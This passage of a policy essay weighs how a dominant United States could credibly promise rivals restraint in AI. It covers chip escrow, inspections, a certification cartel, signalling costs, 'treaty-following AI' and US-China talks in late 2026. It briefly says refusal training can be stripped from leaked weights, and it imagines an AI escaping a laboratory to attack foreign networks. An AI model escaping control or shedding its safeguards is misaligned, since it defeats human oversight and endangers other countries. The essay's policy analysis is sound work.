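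In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest a form of escrow, in which an outsider holds something valuable that the United States would lose by breaking its word. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over a network. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

If an escrow returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to attack. Chips avoid this problem because they can stay abroad indefinitely while their owner uses them. Deciding how much to deposit is harder. Assets worth 2 percent of American output today would be worth 0.2 percent if AI multiplied output tenfold, so a deposit that would have been a serious loss at signing might later be trivial. A government with overwhelming power might also take the chips back by force, though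 it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival.

In practice, dependence on chips has mostly restrained the weaker side. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The United States could do this because China needs American technology. An agreement to restrain the leader would have to make the leader depend on the weaker side, and the leader would have to accept this voluntarily.

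### What rivals can see

Inspections can give other states time to act against a cheater. If detecting a breach takes *d* months, responding takes *r* and the cheater needs *b* months to gain a decisive advantage, inspections help only if *d* + *r* < *b*. If states need three months to detect a secret project and two to respond, they can stop one that takes nine months. But if AI makes the cheater's research three times as fast, the project takes only three months, and the five months needed to detect and stop it are too long. Verification therefore has to improve as AI does, or the agreement has to ban much earlier steps toward a decisive advantage.

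Verifying restraint by AI systems is especially difficult. As Patell and Guest explain, a rival would have to be satisfied that the systems it knew about could not or would not help to attack it, and that no secret systems existed. Confirming the second point might require tracking large amounts of computing throughout the United States. The first could stop being true after the inspectors left, because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests.

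Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the Kreps collection, call AI a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors of an AI model might need to see its code, its training data and how the armed forces use it, which could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the most capable models.

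One proposal is to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Policy has created such differences before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they kept the missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets still stood above ground and used liquid fuel, so observers could tell them apart. Governments could likewise put a cryptographic mark in military AI, run it on special chips and separate networks, and require it to give reasons that people can audit.

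Vaynman and Volpe want a "cartel" of leading states and companies to set these rules. Members would audit each other and supply military AI only to allies who complied. Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members kept sensitive technology from India until 2008. Companies might join to get higher prices from governments for certified products, or to avoid losing customers. The American chemical industry, for example, faced losses of up to $600 million a year if it was excluded from markets under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments can also make compliance cheaper, as they do by providing customs checks for the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds.

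A mark mainly identifies systems whose owners are willing to declare them. A state could still put an unmarked civilian model in a drone, and an AI could design weapons on an ordinary commercial server. The cartel would make some military forces easier to watch, but it would reveal much less about who was close to superintelligence.

Vaynman and Volpe say their cartel can work only if cheaters cannot keep a secret advantage for long, the rules do not expose companies' secrets, and the first state to build AGI does not gain a massive ability to eliminate its adversaries. They expect the leading powers to reach major milestones close together, and cite DeepSeek as evidence. The cartel therefore depends on rough parity. A member with a decisive lead would have little reason to keep its military systems visible, and exclusion from the cartel would not hurt it.

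### Restraining the leader from within

Patell and Guest start from a harder case, in which the United States gains a decisive advantage and its rivals fear that it will threaten their survival. They call such a threat "trampling", and they define restraint as being able to trample rivals but credibly promising not to. They recommend restraint in the United States' own interest, because reassured rivals would have less reason to launch a preventive war.

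An assurance a country gives today may not hold once it has far more power. Incentives that seem large now may look small by then, and its leaders may be replaced or become more ambitious. Patell and Guest adapt models of signalling in international crises to see which costs could make the assurance believable.

Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 10 by trampling its rival and lose 3 if the rival started a preventive war. A leader with no wish to trample anyone would give up as much as 3 to avoid that war. The aggressive leader would give up as much as 13, because peace also gives it the chance to gain the 10. An expensive gesture of reassurance therefore doesn't show that a leader is peaceful, since an aggressive one has more reason to make it. The gesture doesn't make trampling less attractive either, because the money is gone whatever the leader does next. A penalty for breaking a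 promise not to trample the rival can work, but it has to be at least 10.

A public promise gives a leader a reason to keep an agreement if voters or foreign governments would punish the leader for breaking it. American voters might not object to a broken promise that seemed to benefit their country, and a dominant United States could ignore foreign governments. Patell and Guest think a leader would still have some reason to keep the promise, because ruling as a hated tyrant might be less attractive than prospering as an admired leader, but they doubt it would be enough.

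They propose several measures that would not need major technical breakthroughs. The United States could:

- hold regular talks in which officials explain their aims and learn whether rivals believe them
- appoint military and political leaders with a record of restraint
- write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI systems should behave
- stop the defence secretary from limiting what Congress learns about secret weapons programmes that use AI
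- require the president to consult Congress before a first strike.

The last measure would need careful drafting. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A president could also order it as a covert action and, in extraordinary circumstances, tell only eight senior members of Congress. Patell and Guest suggest tightening those exceptions. Some of these reforms could backfire, since new rules for secret AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were coming.

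Domestic law could bind the United States even if no foreign state could punish it. But like any constitutional limit, the law would have to be in force while the president still needed people to carry out orders. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which may make Congress more eager to limit the president, but he could veto such a bill.

AI systems could themselves help enforce an agreement. Patell and Guest compare writing sovereignty into the systems' specifications with proposals for "treaty-following AI", which would refuse orders that broke a treaty, as a warhead cannot. If a government relied on AI for its weapons, planning and cyber operations, and every copy refused to help with a breach, the treaty would still constrain that government to some extent even if no rival remained to enforce it. Of the proposals here, this comes closest to binding a single controller.

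It would also require several things that nobody can yet do. Developers can't reliably stop users from getting around an AI's refusals. A leader could retrain the system, or ask it to help build a successor without the restriction. An AI that refused to help with weapons might still make a scientific discovery that its owner could use to build them. Patell and Guest consider designing each generation of AI to pass the restriction on to the next, but developers could not then correct their mistakes, which is also the drawback of training a model never to help with a coup.

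Other mechanisms would build restraint into weapons or infrastructure. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after an attack on its owner, or a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. It would reassure rivals only if such weapons made up most of the American arsenal and nobody could trick their sensors. "Automatic degradation" would shut down something valuable, such as the power supply to military data centres, if the United States struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar structure, because UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But under automatic degradation, a rival could switch off American defences by faking evidence of a first strike. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept any such mechanism today.

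They also accept that restraint probably wouldn't reassure a rival that was sure the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. Real rivals are likely to be less certain. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The combined risk is 21 percent. If American assurances reduced the last figure to 35 percent, the combined risk would fall to about 15 percent. In the earlier bargaining example, attack became worthwhile at about 17 percent if the rival expected hard bargaining, so this reduction would be enough to prevent a war. A rival that expected to catch up would also need reassurance only until it did.

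This is the most persuasive part of their case, but it concerns the period before anyone has a decisive lead. Modest promises can avert a preventive attack while rivals are still unsure of the outcome, but they may do nothing to restrain the United States once it has won.

### Arrangements in place by November 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on how the companies govern themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Outside auditors could eventually help with verification, but the accord gives foreign governments no right to see their findings. It also doesn't limit what the US government may do with the companies' AI. A call by 22 leaders that month for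 control of frontier models was not binding either.

The United States and China went a little further at their summit in September. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue in November and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. But Trump told reporters that the United States would not slow down, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed the United States was at least a year ahead and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

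The bargaining model predicts a similar attitude from a state that expects to stay ahead. The American lead makes inspections or limits more valuable to China and less attractive to the United States.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstandings, and the direct channel would let the two countries alert each other to serious incidents. Bessent warned that their interests would not always coincide.

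Exchanging test methods would not reveal test results, and nothing in the speech would let either country check what the other was building. The channel could still be useful. If an AI escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, a quick warning might keep China from mistaking the attack for a government operation. Both countries would want that warning even if one were far ahead, so this part of the arrangement might survive a shift in power better than a more ambitious treaty would. But the leading country could keep quiet about an incident that revealed how far its AI had advanced.

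Trump and Xi announced no major breakthrough when they met again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account included promises of greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability". The American government had not yet published its own. Chinese state media reported that Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

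The new chip restrictions had come out three days earlier, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Neither the US nor China has publicly accepted a limit on its most capable AI or given another country anything valuable as a guarantee. Trump, who had two years left in office, told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we'll never have a problem".
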